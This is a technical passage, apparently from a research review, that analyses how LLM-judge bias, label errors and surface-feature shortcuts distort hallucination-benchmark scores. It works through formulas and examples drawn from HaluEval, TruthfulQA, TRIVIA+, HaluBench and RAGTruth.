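| Main annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% |
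| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.0% | 29.7% (its own) |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.7% (its own) | 22.3% |

Gemma marked its own answers as hallucinated 10 percentage points less often than Llama's. The five judges that had written none of the answers found gaps of 7 to 14 points in the same direction, so Gemma shows no sign of bias toward its own answers. Llama was the exception, marking slightly fewer of its own answers as hallucinated than Gemma's. It identified 37% of its own hallucinated answers, 49% of Gemma's and only 24% of Mistral's. The difference between the first two rates suggests bias toward its own answers, but the low rate for Mistral means a general weakness as a judge could explain the result equally well.

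This test involved two small models and no judge of the kind that large evaluations use. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled no answers from models in their own families, so their results cannot show whether they would favour such answers.

Researchers can avoid the question of whether a judge is biased for or against its own model family by choosing a judge from outside the families they compare. Jang and colleagues used a Gemma judge to label the output of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models. In Amatya and colleagues' main comparison, every model was a version of the same Llama model, so a preference for or against that family would have affected all the models about equally. A public ranking that includes every major developer cannot avoid the question with a single judge, so it needs judges from several families, and human labels to show which judge is right when they disagree.

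## How label errors change a benchmark score

The error in a benchmark's result depends on more than the share of wrong labels. For a model's hallucination rate, it also depends on how common hallucinations are and whether the labels contain more false alarms or more misses. For a detector's score, it also depends on whether the detector tends to be wrong on the same examples as the labels.

### Hallucination rates

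Two numbers describe the errors in a set of labels. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that have the label "hallucinated", and specificity is the share of correct answers that have the label "correct". If $\theta$ is a model's true hallucination rate, the benchmark will on average report

$$\text{observed rate}=\theta\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\theta)\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

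The first product is the hallucinations that are labeled correctly, and the second is the answers wrongly labeled as hallucinations. Epidemiologists use the same relationship to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a model gives 2,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, and the labels have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The labels correctly mark 90 of the hallucinations but also mark 95 of the 1,900 correct answers as hallucinated. The benchmark therefore reports 185 hallucinated answers, or 9.25%, when the true rate is 5%. The table shows results for other models with the same label sensitivity and specificity.

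| True rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Observed rate | False alarms as a share of "hallucinated" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36.0% | 3.0% | 39.0% | 8% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 22.0% | 18% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4.75% | 9.25% | 51% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 4.95% | 5.85% | 85% |

With these labels, the measured hallucination rate is nearly accurate for the weakest model but far too high for the strongest. A stronger model gives more correct answers that can be mislabeled as hallucinations, and fewer hallucinations that can be missed, so the two kinds of error no longer roughly cancel. A model that never hallucinated would still have a measured rate of 5%. If developers halved a model's true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 6.7% to 5.85%.

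False alarms and misses cancel out at only one true hallucination rate, which is one third for these labels. The benchmark overstates hallucination when the true rate is lower and understates it when the true rate is higher. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive this crossing point for accuracy in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their example, a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%.

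A judge can therefore look reliable because researchers tested it on a model near the judge's crossing point. In the 900-answer experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 with the correctness prompt put Mistral's hallucination rate at 52.3%, compared with the annotator's 51.0%. The figures were close only because Claude's 24 false alarms and 20 misses nearly cancelled out. With the same error rates, Claude would report a rate of about 20% for a model that hallucinated 5% of the time.

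That calculation assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which may not be true. A stronger model's correct answers might be easier to recognise, and its remaining mistakes harder to spot. Differences in error rates can also change the ranking of models. When the rates are equal, and sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, a model with a higher true hallucination rate always has a higher observed rate. But suppose one model hallucinates 5% of the time and another 8%, and the second writes plain answers, for which the labels' specificity is 0.99 instead of 0.95. The observed rates are then 9.25% and 8.1%, so the worse model appears better.

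Published hallucination rates are now low enough for label errors to matter. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports at least one major incorrect claim in 22.0% of responses from o3 and 4.8% of those from gpt-5-thinking. Another OpenAI chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, reports a rate between 0.7% and 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking on three sets of prompts. If the labels had wrongly flagged 5% of correct items on those prompts, these errors alone would have pushed the rate above 1.0%, so they can have wrongly flagged at most about 1%.

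A low observed rate puts no such limit on misses. With no false alarms, an observed rate of 1% could mean a true rate of 1.1% and a sensitivity of 0.90, or a true rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 0.20. The lower sensitivity is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an LLM judge monitoring automated transaction assistants caught only about a fifth of failure patterns, and concludes that a judged rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. Researchers who have measured sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate, but the result becomes unstable when the two add up to little more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes.

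### Random label error and AUROC

A detector's AUROC depends on pairs of answers, and both labels in a pair can be wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive how label errors affect AUROC in an appendix to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Their detectors are uncertainty scores, which estimate how unsure a model is of its own answer, but the derivation holds for any detector.

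Let $a$ be the share of "correct" labels that are right, $b$ the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right, and $A$ the detector's true AUROC. Santilli and colleagues call $a$ and $b$ the true positive and true negative rates, but those names usually refer to sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of truly correct and truly hallucinated answers that are labeled correctly. Putting sensitivity and specificity into the formula will generally give the wrong result.

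Now pick one answer at random from those labelled correct and one from those labelled hallucinated. The benchmark gives the detector credit if it scores the second answer higher. If label errors are random, meaning unrelated to the detector's score once the true label is fixed, there are four cases:

| "Correct" label | "Hallucinated" label | Probability | Chance of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | $ab$ | $A$ |
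| Wrong | Right | $(1-a)b$ | 0.5, since both answers are hallucinated |
| Right | Wrong | $a(1-b)$ | 0.5, since both answers are correct |
| Wrong | Wrong | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $1-A$, since the true order is reversed |

Multiplying each probability by its chance of credit and adding the results gives

$$\text{observed AUROC}=abA+(1-a)(1-b)(1-A)+0.5\,[(1-a)b+a(1-b)].$$

Writing $A$ as $0.5+(A-0.5)$ and collecting terms simplifies this to

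$$\text{observed AUROC}=0.5+(a+b-1)(A-0.5).$$

If a detector has a true AUROC of 0.85 and the labels have $a=b=0.9$, the measured AUROC is 0.78. The four cases contribute 0.6885, 0.045, 0.045 and 0.0015 to that total. The short formula also gives $0.5+0.8\times0.35=0.78$.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved the same relationship for classifiers in general in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015). In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues independently derived the special case where half the answers are hallucinated and each label has a probability $p$ of being flipped. The observed AUROC is then $A(1-2p)+p$, where $A$ is the AUROC with correct labels. With $p=0.1$, this again turns 0.85 into 0.78.

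The main text of the paper by Santilli and colleagues describes AUROC under random label error as "noisy but unbiased". This is wrong in the statistical sense, since an unbiased estimate would average 0.85 in the example and this one averages 0.78. Their appendix correctly says that the estimate is biased toward 0.5. The better of two detectors still scores higher on average if $a+b$ is greater than 1, because random errors shrink every detector's distance from 0.5 by the same factor.

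The shrinkage still makes detectors harder to compare. In the example, a gap of 0.04 between two detectors becomes 0.032, so it takes more answers to tell the gap from chance. Scores from benchmarks with different label quality are not comparable. Label errors also limit the highest expected score, and even a perfect detector scores only $(a+b)/2$, or 0.90 in the example. If a detector scores well above this ceiling on a large benchmark, the label errors cannot be random.

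The same number of flipped labels distorts a benchmark score much more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the other 900 are correct, and 10% of the labels in each group are flipped. Then 180 answers are labeled "hallucinated", but only 90 of them are. The table shows how label errors change the measured score when the true AUROC is 0.85.

| Share of answers hallucinated | $a$ | $b$ | Shrinkage factor $a+b-1$ | Observed AUROC |
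|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

As models improve, a hallucination detector of constant quality will appear to get worse on benchmarks built from the models' natural outputs, unless the labels also become more accurate.

Label errors preserve the ranking of detectors only on average, and a benchmark usually has a single set of labels. Its errors may by chance fall on answers that one detector ranks well. LLM judges add to this problem because they can give a different verdict when asked again. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC could reach 0.04 when the labels came from one judge. They recommend calculating AUROC separately for several judges and prompts, then averaging. This reduces the variation between judges, but the average is still too low because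 label errors shrink each score.

Some of the variation came from bad answer keys. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks what the kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are, and the key is "(Wild) at", apparently "wild cat" with the "c" missing. Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year.

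### Correlated label error

Label errors can change the ranking systematically when they depend on something that also affects a detector's score. Santilli and colleagues give rare words as a possible example. An answer in unusual words shares fewer words with the reference, so a word-overlap rule is more likely to mislabel it as hallucinated. These words may also make the model less certain, which raises an uncertainty score. The detector then gets credit for flagging a correct answer. Santilli and colleagues found a similar effect for answer length.

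The eight invented answers below show how label errors can reverse the ranking of two detectors. A word-overlap rule mislabels answer 4, which is false but repeats most of the reference, and answer 5, which is true but unusually worded. One detector responds mainly to false facts and the other mainly to unusual wording.

| Answer | Truth | Benchmark label | Fact detector | Wording detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
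| 1 | hallucinated | hallucinated | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | hallucinated | hallucinated | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | hallucinated | hallucinated | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | hallucinated | correct | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | correct | hallucinated | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | correct | correct | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | correct | correct | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | correct | correct | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Scored against the truth, the fact detector correctly ranks 15 of the 16 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, and the wording detector ranks 12. Using the benchmark labels instead lowers the fact detector's score to 13 and raises the wording detector's to 16.

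| | Fact detector | Wording detector |
|---|---|---|
| True AUROC | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Expected AUROC if the two errors were random | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| AUROC with the labels above | 0.81 | 1.00 |

In both lower rows, a quarter of the labels in each group are wrong. Random errors would lower both scores and, on average, leave the fact detector ahead. The correlated errors give the wording detector a perfect score, although even a detector that was always right would average only 0.75 if the errors were random.

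Most of the wording detector's gain comes from pairs in which one label is wrong. Both answers in such a pair have the same true status, so a detector that responds only to the truth should get about half of these pairs right by chance. The wording detector gets credit for all six. A formula by Ielanskyi and colleagues for errors that depend on the answer still uses 0.5 for these pairs, so it gives the wording detector a score of 0.81 instead of 1.00. Their numerical check used randomly generated data, which would not have exposed the problem.

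Their experiments show how far a researcher could improve a detector's apparent rank by choosing the labelling rule. They used the average over several LLM judges as a reference, then looked for the rule that most favoured each detector. Perplexity, which is based on the average probability of an answer's words, was among the top three detectors in 12.5% of cases under the reference and 44.4% under its most favourable rule. For a detector based on the least probable word, the share rose from 12.5% to 50%. Picking the best of many rules would raise these figures somewhat even if all label errors were random, so the increases do not measure correlated error alone.

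### How people labelled TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels directly by scoring the same detectors on several versions of one benchmark's labels. They built the benchmark, TRIVIA+, from questions in five existing datasets. Each question has a reference text, and these texts average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000. Three models answered the questions. To find more hallucinations, the team kept questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. The benchmark contains 3,224 answers, 35% of them labelled hallucinated under the criterion of reference faithfulness.

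Eighteen annotators marked each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supplementary sentences were those that made no claim relevant to the question. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least one sentence was marked contradicted or not mentioned. For about a third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence, and up to four more joined if those two disagreed. Chen and colleagues then removed several weak annotators and had three people label each of the remaining items.

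After two rounds of training, single annotators were right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent and there had been only two possible labels, two who agreed would have been right about 92% of the time, so annotators seem to have shared some mistakes. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three such annotators would be right about 87% of the time. Removing weak annotators should have improved on that, but the final labels, which Chen and colleagues call clean, probably still contain a fair number of errors. Agreement among annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46.

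### Random flips

In one version of the test labels, Chen and colleagues flipped 15% at random. They report F1 and accuracy for this experiment and not AUROC, but accuracy should shrink in the same way. A detector with a true accuracy of $s$ keeps its credit on the unflipped labels it matched and gains credit on the flipped labels it had not matched. Its expected accuracy is therefore

$$s(1-p)+(1-s)p=0.5+(1-2p)(s-0.5).$$

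With $p=0.15$, the factor $1-2p$ is 0.7. The table compares this prediction with the results for five detectors. Three are the same LLM judge with a plain prompt, a prompt with three examples added, and an automatically improved prompt. The fourth, SelfCheckGPT, generates more answers to the question and measures whether they are consistent with the first. The fifth is a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on TRIVIA+. The last two columns show the share of answers each detector flagged, calculated from the published scores.

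| Detector | Accuracy, clean labels | Predicted after flips | Actual after flips | Flagged, clean labels | Flagged after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, plain prompt | 74.9% | 67.4% | 66.4% | 47% | 47% |
| Judge, with examples | 73.8% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge, improved prompt | 71.8% | 65.3% | 64.8% | 51% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 72.7% | 65.9% | 60.5% | 46% | 65% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 75.7% | 68.0% | 57.8% | 40% | 69% |

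The formula is accurate to about one percentage point for the three judges, which is within the variation expected from random flips on a test set of 645 answers. Its result is too high by 5 points for the fine-tuned model and by 10 for SelfCheckGPT, far more than chance would explain.

The likely cause is how Chen and colleagues set thresholds. The judges give yes-or-no verdicts, which stay the same when the labels change. SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model give numerical scores, and for these they chose the threshold that maximised F1 on the test labels. The last two columns show that both detectors flagged many more answers after the flips, which indicates that the threshold was chosen again. Flagging more answers can raise F1 on noisy labels even as accuracy falls.

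As a result, SelfCheckGPT dropped from first place on accuracy to last, even though the label errors were random. This is consistent with the earlier result, which concerns AUROC, because AUROC uses no threshold. Menon and colleagues found that AUROC and balanced error (the average of the error rates on the two classes) are essentially the only common measures for which the best detector on noisy labels is always the best on clean ones. For F1, the best threshold generally depends on how the labels are wrong.

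### Labels from dissenting annotators

Chen and colleagues made two other versions of the labels to imitate human error, aiming for 15% wrong labels in each. In one, they picked annotators at random and replaced the final label wherever those annotators had disagreed with it. In the other, they replaced final labels with dissenting votes from any annotator.

Detectors lost less accuracy when labels were changed to match human dissent than when they were flipped at random. The judge with examples fell from 73.8% to 71.6% with dissenting annotators' labels and to 68.4% with dissenting votes, compared with 65.6% after random flips. If 15% of the labels changed, the judge had matched the clean label on only about 57% of the answers that dissenting annotators relabeled. Detectors therefore do worse on many of the answers that people dispute. Chen and colleagues suggest that these are hard cases,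 where detector errors and label errors partly offset each other. In some of them, the dissenting annotator may also have been right.

### Labels made by an LLM judge

The largest distortion came from labels assigned by an LLM. Chen and colleagues state that every noisy version has 15% wrong labels, but they also report that the LLM's labels are only 74.9% accurate, so about 25% are wrong. The comparison with random flips is therefore between different amounts of error. The judge with the plain prompt also has an accuracy of exactly 74.9%, and the LLM received the same prompt, so the labels are almost certainly that judge's verdicts.

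| Detector | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, judge's labels | F1, clean labels | F1, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, with examples | 73.8% | 93.0% | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| Judge, improved prompt | 71.8% | 91.3% | 0.670 | 0.912 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 75.7% | 74.7% | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 72.7% | 68.5% | 0.663 | 0.708 |
| Perfect detector (calculated) | 100% | 74.9% | 1.000 | 0.694 |

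Measured against the judge's labels, a detector that used the same model as the judge, with three examples added to its prompt, scored 18 percentage points higher than a perfect detector would. It agreed with the labels on 93% of the answers, compared with about 62% if its mistakes had been unrelated to the judge's. The published accuracies imply that it repeated about 88% of the judge's mistakes, which is unsurprising given that both used the same model.

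Some of these shared mistakes may really be errors in the clean labels, but not all of them can be. The judge and the detector agree on a verdict that contradicts the clean label for about 22% of the answers. Even if 13% of the clean labels were wrong, as the estimate for three annotators would imply, at least 9% of the answers would still be shared mistakes.

The F1 scores of SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model also rose, but their accuracy fell. The judge labelled about 47% of the answers as hallucinated, compared with 35% in the clean labels, and F1 tends to rise when the class it measures becomes more common. If a program flagged every answer, its F1 would rise from 0.51 to 0.64. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that judge-made labels make detectors built on the same judge look better than they are, but it does not show that this happens for every detector that uses a language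 model.

Chen and colleagues also trained detectors on the noisy labels and tested them on the clean ones. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, while the two judges that used labelled examples changed by less than 0.015. With 645 test answers, a drop of two or three points could be partly chance. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that errors that depend on the answer are more harmful than random ones, but in this experiment random flips lowered the fine-tuned model's F1 as much as any other kind of error.

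## Labels that can be guessed from wording or format

A benchmark can be a poor test even when its labels are accurate. If its false answers are usually longer than its true ones, a detector can score well just by measuring length. Length is then a shortcut, a surface feature that lets the detector predict the label without assessing whether the claim is true.

To test whether wording or format reveals the label, researchers give a program the answers without the questions or source texts and measure how often it predicts the label correctly. If the two labels are equally common, guessing is right 50% of the time, and a much higher score means that the answers alone contain clues to the label. However, the program may also be using factual knowledge. For example, a program with some chemistry in its training data can reject "Water can be turned into wine" without the question. The most convincing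 tests therefore use methods that have no factual knowledge, such as a rule that predicts the label from the answer's length.

### Length in HaluEval

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja found that a rule labelling every answer over 27 characters as hallucinated is right 93.3% of the time on HaluEval's question-answering part. ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time on the same part, and 76.8% when Li and colleagues gave it relevant facts from Wikipedia. Turner and Kurzeja also examined the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Turner advised researchers to stop using that version and HaluEval.

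One HaluEval question asks which city contains 750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue. The correct answer, "New York City", has 13 characters, while the false answer is a full sentence of more than 60 characters that places them in Albany. A reader could identify the false answer here by picking the longer one. That rule doesn't work on the question about Zilpo Road, where "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" both have 15 characters, but such pairs are uncommon.

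Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, report that the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so ChatGPT often exceeded its instructed limit of about five extra words. The type of error requested may also have contributed to the difference in length, since 5,102 of the 10,000 false answers follow the pattern "too general or too specific", and a more specific answer is usually longer.

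ChatGPT's much lower score suggests that it did not rely on length. A detector trained on HaluEval is more likely to do so, because training reinforces the use of any feature that predicts the label.

### Elimination tricks on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA originally had models answer its 817 questions in their own words, but many researchers use a multiple-choice version with one correct answer and several false ones. Turner examined 256 of these questions and found two ways to narrow down the options without reading the question.

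One way to guess the answer is to use the fact that only one option can be correct. For example, the four options for "Can water be turned into wine?" are that water cannot be turned into wine, that miracles allow it, that Jesus did it, and that it can be done. If miracles allow it or Jesus did it, then it can be done, so two options would be correct. Eliminating the miracles and Jesus options leaves "it cannot" and "it can", and a guess between them is right half the time.

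The other trick is to pick the odd one out. Three of the four options are versions of "yes", so the odd one out is "no", which is correct. This works because the benchmark's wrong answers are often several versions of the same misconception.

Turner and Kurzeja combined the tricks by using whichever one left fewer options and guessing among those. In theory this gives 79.6% accuracy, compared with 22.4% for random guessing, though Turner later found a mistake in the hand analysis and said that 79.6% may be slightly too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 66.6% when it applied the tricks without seeing the questions. Some of that accuracy may have come from facts in its training data rather than from the tricks.

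Turner also found 19 questions (7.4%) with no clear date and judged that the correct answer to about 15 of them could plausibly change. One asks whether more than 20% of Americans have passports, a share that had reached about 40% by 2024. Another asks when the most recent pandemic occurred. Rewriting the false options would not fix these ordinary labelling problems.

### The two-choice version

After seeing a draft of Turner's analysis, TruthfulQA's creators released a version with one true and one false answer per question. They chose false answers that expressed the misconception and, where possible, matched the true answer in format and length. Neither elimination trick works with only two options.

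The builders argued that the old scores were probably still valid. Their original method measured the probability the model assigned to each option separately, so the model could not compare the options. Other researchers later began showing all the options at once. When the builders compared models on the old and new versions, the scores tracked each other closely. Nearly all models did better with two options, which the builders took as evidence that the extra options had not helped.

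The higher scores are weak evidence that the elimination tricks had not inflated the old ones, because guessing is easier with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It will score 80% with two options, but about 69% on the old version. The tricks could therefore add up to 11 points to its old score without pushing it above the new one. The close match between old and new scores is better evidence that the tricks had not changed how models compared, although it would also occur if every model used them about equally.

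The two-choice version has its own shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small language model Qwen3-4B on half of the pairs without showing it the questions. On the other half, it picked the true answer 83% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from knowledge, because many of the answers are complete claims that can be judged without the question. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model may not use a shortcut when it can see the question.

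They recommend answer matching, in which a model answers without seeing any options and a second model compares its answer with the reference. On a set of mathematics problems, even a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a program that checks mathematical answers. Its agreement coefficient, which is similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.97, compared with 0.26 for multiple choice. Answer matching removes shortcuts in the options, but the labels still depend on the answer key and on an LLM judge.

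### An audit with six surface features

Namjoo and colleagues predicted whether each answer in the two-choice version was true using only features of its wording: whether it opened with a negation, how many negations it contained, how much it hedged, its word count, its average word length, and its number of distinct words. Their logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.715.

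Negation was the strongest cue. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false answers, and removing both negation features lowered AUROC to 0.592. This is only partly a flaw, since the correct response to a misconception is often "no". But a model that tends to deny things would get credit for knowledge it doesn't have.

To reduce the problem, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to these patterns. They gave each pair $i$ the score

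$$b_i=\sum_{f=1}^{6}|\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta_{i,f}\,\bar{\Delta}_f>0].$$

Here $\beta_f$ is the regression weight of feature $f$, $\Delta_{i,f}$ is the standardized difference between the true and false answers in the pair, and $\bar{\Delta}_f$ is the average difference across the dataset. If true answers usually contain more negations than false ones, that feature raises the score of a pair that fits the pattern and adds nothing to the score of a pair whose false answer has more negations. Their program removed the highest-scoring pair, recalculated everything, and repeated this until AUROC was at most 0.53. It then restored any pairs that did not push AUROC back above that limit.

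This left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528. The ranking of 14 models on these pairs correlated at 0.915 with their ranking on the full set, where 1 means the same order. Random selections of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. The cleaning therefore had no clear effect on the ranking beyond the effect of using fewer questions.

The effect on trained classifiers was larger. Namjoo and colleagues created 131 reversed pairs, in which the false answers had features typical of true ones, such as an opening negation. A classifier using the internal representations of Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer in only 26.7% of these pairs after training on the full TruthfulQA, but in 45.0% after training on the 476 pairs. It did about equally well on 131 naturally written pairs after training on either set. Five of the nine classifiers tested did significantly better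 on the reversed pairs when trained on the 476 pairs.

The audit limits only the clues that its six features can detect. Other researchers had cleaned HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to make its answers harder to guess without the question. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the answer options alone, it reached 87% accuracy on the original and 93% on the cleaned version.

### PARALLAX

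Hussain and Kantarcioglu argued in *PARALLAX* (May 2026) that shortcuts explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets. Many were probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). The two probes that stand out in the results, SAPLMA (2023) and DRIFT, both learn from labelled examples. SAPLMA reads one layer of the model, while DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduced, uses differences between layers.

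Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran all 22 detectors on only one of the study's 12 models, Llama-3.3-70B. On the other 11, they tested only SAPLMA, SelfCheckGPT, DRIFT and a variant of DRIFT, each on two datasets.

They divided the datasets into two kinds. They write that in HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal dataset, the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer. In RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model answers freely and the labels are added later. Their control measured word similarity between the false answer and the reference. The table shows AUROC for this control and three of the detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, alongside the results of the six-feature audit.

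| Dataset | Similarity control | Six surface features | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Legal | 0.89 | | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RAGTruth | | | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.97 (HaluEval items only) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

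Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that high scores on the first four datasets mostly reflect how the benchmarks were built, and that most detectors are near chance on freely generated text. They consider DRIFT and SAPLMA the consistent exceptions because both did well on HaluBench. They report that DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Random errors in the new labels are unlikely to explain this drop, because about 37% of the labels in each class would have to be wrong.

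#### Whether HaluEval shows both answers

HaluEval's protocol shows the model only one answer, chosen at random from the correct and the hallucinated one. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues also supplied the correct answer, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 49.2%. Earlier results on HaluEval therefore may not have the flaw that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe. However, the length shortcut is present even when a detector sees one answer at a time.

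The results also offer little evidence that published detectors exploit the flaw. On HaluEval, 15 of the 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.58. Six scored above 0.85, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu built five of those.

Some of the low scores may come from how the detectors were implemented. ACT and the variant of DRIFT are both described as logistic regressions on concatenated hidden states, yet they scored 0.48 and 0.95 on HaluEval. SAPLMA also learns from labels but scored 0.54, even though length alone identifies most of the false answers. A working probe would normally pick up that difference in length.

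#### Whether the control is fair

The similarity control measures how closely the words of two texts match, giving rare words more weight. If it scores each answer by its similarity to the reference, it uses information that a detector in normal use doesn't have. On the question about Zilpo Road, "U.S. Highway 60" matches the reference exactly and would score 1, while "U.S. Highway 70" would score about 0.67 if all words had equal weight. With this scoring, any dataset whose correct answers are copies of the references would give an AUROC of 1, even if its true and false answers did not differ in length or style.

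The published formula instead compares only the false answer with the reference, which gives one number per pair, but calculating AUROC requires a score for every answer. The 0.69 result on TruthfulQA also rules out a simple comparison of each answer with an identical reference, so it is unclear what the control measured. The length rule and the six-feature audit are better evidence of shortcuts in HaluEval because they use only the answer itself.

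Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector's result as an artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. But two methods can have the same AUROC for different reasons, so a better test would check whether a detector still works among answers of similar length and style. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also apply their rule inconsistently, because they count DRIFT's AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval as free of artefacts even though it is within 0.02 of the control's.

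They report that the control explains 81% of the variation in detector scores on the first four datasets. That figure does not fit their results if all the detectors are included. The control has only one score per dataset, so it cannot explain the differences between detectors on the same dataset, which are much larger than the differences between datasets.

#### Whether HaluBench answers are freely generated

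Most HaluBench answers are not freely generated. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, describe how they assembled the benchmark:

| Source | Answers | Origin of the false answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | ChatGPT wrote them on purpose |
| FinanceBench, DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 4,000 | GPT-4o altered correct answers |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Models produced them while trying to answer |

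Only 6% of the answers are natural outputs. A random sample of 500 would contain about 336 answers from HaluEval and 30 from RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that an LLM judge supplied the labels, but most labels come from how each answer was made. Experts checked 200 examples from the four datasets with altered answers and agreed with about 94% of the labels.

This weakens the evidence that DRIFT and SAPLMA detect real hallucinations. Both reached 0.91 on HaluBench, but two thirds of it comes from HaluEval, and Namjoo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.971 on that part using the six surface features. A probe could therefore score high on HaluBench by detecting length. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although their diagram shows it scoring about 0.50 on freely generated text.

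### Better results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth contains natural hallucinations, so it is the better test of whether detectors work on freely generated text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their results table also includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 came from a probe trained on how much the model's hidden states vary across ten sampled answers.

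Detectors that read the text had already done better. Niu and colleagues published precision and recall, from which AUROC can be calculated if the number of hallucinated answers is known. Ravi and colleagues report that 160 of the 900 RAGTruth answers in HaluBench are hallucinated, and those 900 appear to be RAGTruth's question-answering test set. For a detector with only yes-or-no outputs, AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of correct answers it leaves unflagged, if ties count as half.

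| Detector | Recall | Precision | Correct answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 76.3% | 61.6% | 10% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 90.6% | 33.2% | 39% | 0.76 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.0% | 35.0% | 23% | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 84.4% | 18.8% | 79% | 0.53 |
| Two models questioning each other | 76.9% | 18.7% | 72% | 0.52 |

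Three of the five were clearly better than chance, so a detector that compares an answer with its source can do much better on RAGTruth than the hidden-state probes did. Accuracy alone would not show this, because a program that accepted every answer would be right on 82% of the RAGTruth answers, and GPT-4o was right on 84.3% in tests by Ravi and colleagues.

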